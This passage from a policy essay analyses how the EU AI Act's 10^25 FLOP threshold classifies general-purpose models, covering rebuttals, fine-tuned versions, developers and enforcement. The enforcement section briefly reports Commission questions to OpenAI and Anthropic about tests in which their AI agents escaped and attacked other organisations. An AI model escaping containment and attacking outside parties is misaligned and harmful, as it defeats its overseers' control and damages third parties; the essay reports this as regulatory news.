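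GPT-5 is in a worse position. It led the index when it came out in August 2025, so arguing against classification then would have been hopeless. Thirteen months later it was 17 points behind, or about a year of progress. But Article 52 lets a provider make that argument "with its notification", and only providers whose models the Commission designated individually, not those classified through the compute threshold, can ask for a reassessment after six months. Read literally, the article makes it easier for a 2023 model to escape classification than a 2025 one.

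The Commission might well consider a late argument anyway, since it says the standard for "most advanced" changes over time. But a provider that has to rely on the Commission's goodwill will probably retire the model or keep complying. This seems to be the clearest flaw in the procedure, and it affects general models, not narrow ones.

### Specialised versions of general models

Most specialised products whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP are general models that someone has trained a little further. A strict rule could make every law firm and hospital that did this responsible for the original model's full training compute.

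Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than most models use in their entire training. SEA-LION v3 and Nvidia's tuned Llama each used 1% of the original compute or less, well under the one-third threshold.

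The same rule applies to robot controllers. If a hundred companies built them from one video model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the video model's provider would have duties, but the companies normally would not.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, so the provider's further training doesn't create a new model. If OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Codex by training a general model further, the coding version shares that model's classification and doesn't need its own notification.

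### Who the developers are

The table counts all 36 models by developer. The 2026 additions bring in one new company, Alibaba.

| Developer | General language | Video | Company-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
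| Zhipu AI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Huawei | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aramco | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 3 | 1 | 36 |

Aramco is the only company known to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP solely with a specialised model, and it probably has no duties in the EU. If the Commission excluded all three video generators, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still need nearly all their current staff and procedures.

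A video generator still adds compliance work, because providers must document each model and continuously assess its risks. They can use one copyright policy and some of the same internal safety procedures for all their models. So OpenAI would have to produce a second set of documents and tests for Sora, but wouldn't have to set up a second safety department.

This reasoning no longer holds once a company that trains only media generators crosses the threshold. Kuaishou is the most likely to do so, because Epoch couldn't rule out that its video generator Kling had exceeded 10^25 FLOP and has no Kuaishou language model on its list. Kling would pass the generality test, and if Kuaishou offers it in the EU, it would have to set up a compliance operation for a video generator alone. A biology company such as Basecamp Research could reach the threshold at about the same time, but the rules probably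 wouldn't cover its models because of the type of output they produce.

The companies with the strongest complaint about compute-based rules today are those that train general models with less money than the leaders. Inflection AI has two models on the list, and neither reached the frontier. If it sold one in Europe, it would face the same threshold as OpenAI.

### What the Commission has enforced

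The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving notifications and other information and holding technical talks with providers. Most of these providers signed a voluntary code of practice. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to models, require changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market.

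It used the first of those powers within weeks, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, and he adds that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets:

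- One asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. It concerned copyright and transparency.

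The second set of letters is broader and enforces the duties that begin at around 10^23 FLOP. If the rules have affected narrow media generators at all, it was most likely through these letters, but the recipients are not public.

The later steps have all concerned general models. In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies further questions in early November about tests in which their AI agents had escaped and attacked other organisations. She said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations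 could open in December or January. The Commission's position was that it had only requested information.

The evidence that would settle this question is missing. The European Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. According to a website that seems to be machine-written, the list came out in May 2026, but nothing from the Commission supports this. There is also no public record of a provider successfully rebutting the presumption. The Commission may have accepted some arguments privately, or nobody may have made any. If the Commission published the list and a well-known model above 10^25 FLOP wasn't on it, that would suggest a successful rebuttal.

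### Should the threshold change?

Critics mainly propose raising the threshold or replacing compute with a better measure. The Commission could do much of this without new legislation, since the Act lets it adjust the threshold and add benchmarks.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude nearly every questionable case. It would exclude Metabrain, and almost certainly the three video generators, both Inflection models and every overtaken chatbot with an estimate below the new threshold. Only four models on the public record would remain, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

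The four models estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP (Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4) were all behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index when they came out, although Grok 4 was very close. Six models that led the index have compute estimates, all between 1.6 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-5 when each was the most capable model available. Today's leading models may be well above 10^26, but their developers don't publish the figures. The available evidence suggests that the higher threshold would exempt a handful of narrow models, but also most of the models the law is aimed at.

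A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, which Kumar and Manning modelled, does better. By Epoch's estimates, all six leading models were above it when they came out. When GPT-5 was released, for example, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25. Old models would fall below the threshold as the largest run grew, so outdated chatbots wouldn't stay covered indefinitely. Outsiders can no longer tell what the largest run is, but the Commission can, because providers report their compute to it. The drawback is that a developer planning a run couldn't be sure where the threshold would be by the time the model was ready.

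Replacing compute altogether is harder. Capability tests come closer to what the Act is about, but small developers, more than anyone, need a simple way to tell whether the rules apply to them. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an international pool of experts to work on this (European Commission, 2025). They produced six studies, including one on training compute thresholds and another on how to categorise general-purpose models. In the guidelines that followed, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but keeps it as the most suitable approach at present, and says it may use benchmarks later.

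Defenders of the current rules can point to those guidelines. Heim and Koessler argued that compute should serve as a first filter, followed by better evidence, and the procedure broadly works that way. The output criterion excludes models for games, weather, advertising and probably biology. The one-third rule protects companies that adapt other people's models, and the rebuttal is available for any models that remain. The Commission's proposed general-purpose threshold was too low, but the Commission raised it tenfold before the rules took effect, after finding that its examples of smaller models came from universities and nonprofits that the Act wasn't meant for.

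I find the defenders more convincing on narrow models, with a reservation about video. The output test covers video models as a class, although the Commission itself describes them as usually narrower, and excluding them depends on an untested rebuttal. Most of this could be fixed by a sentence in the guidelines saying that models that generate only video will be compared with the best models of every kind. The critics have a stronger case on chatbots that newer models have overtaken, because the rules give those chatbots no way out and the threshold has not kept up with the frontier.

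The state laws in effect in California, New York and Illinois test the critics' first proposal, since all three use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No narrow model is publicly known to be covered by them. Their definitions don't make clear whether they cover video generators, which was also unclear in Europe before the guidelines. The states have had no reason to settle this because no video generator is known to be near 10^26 FLOP.
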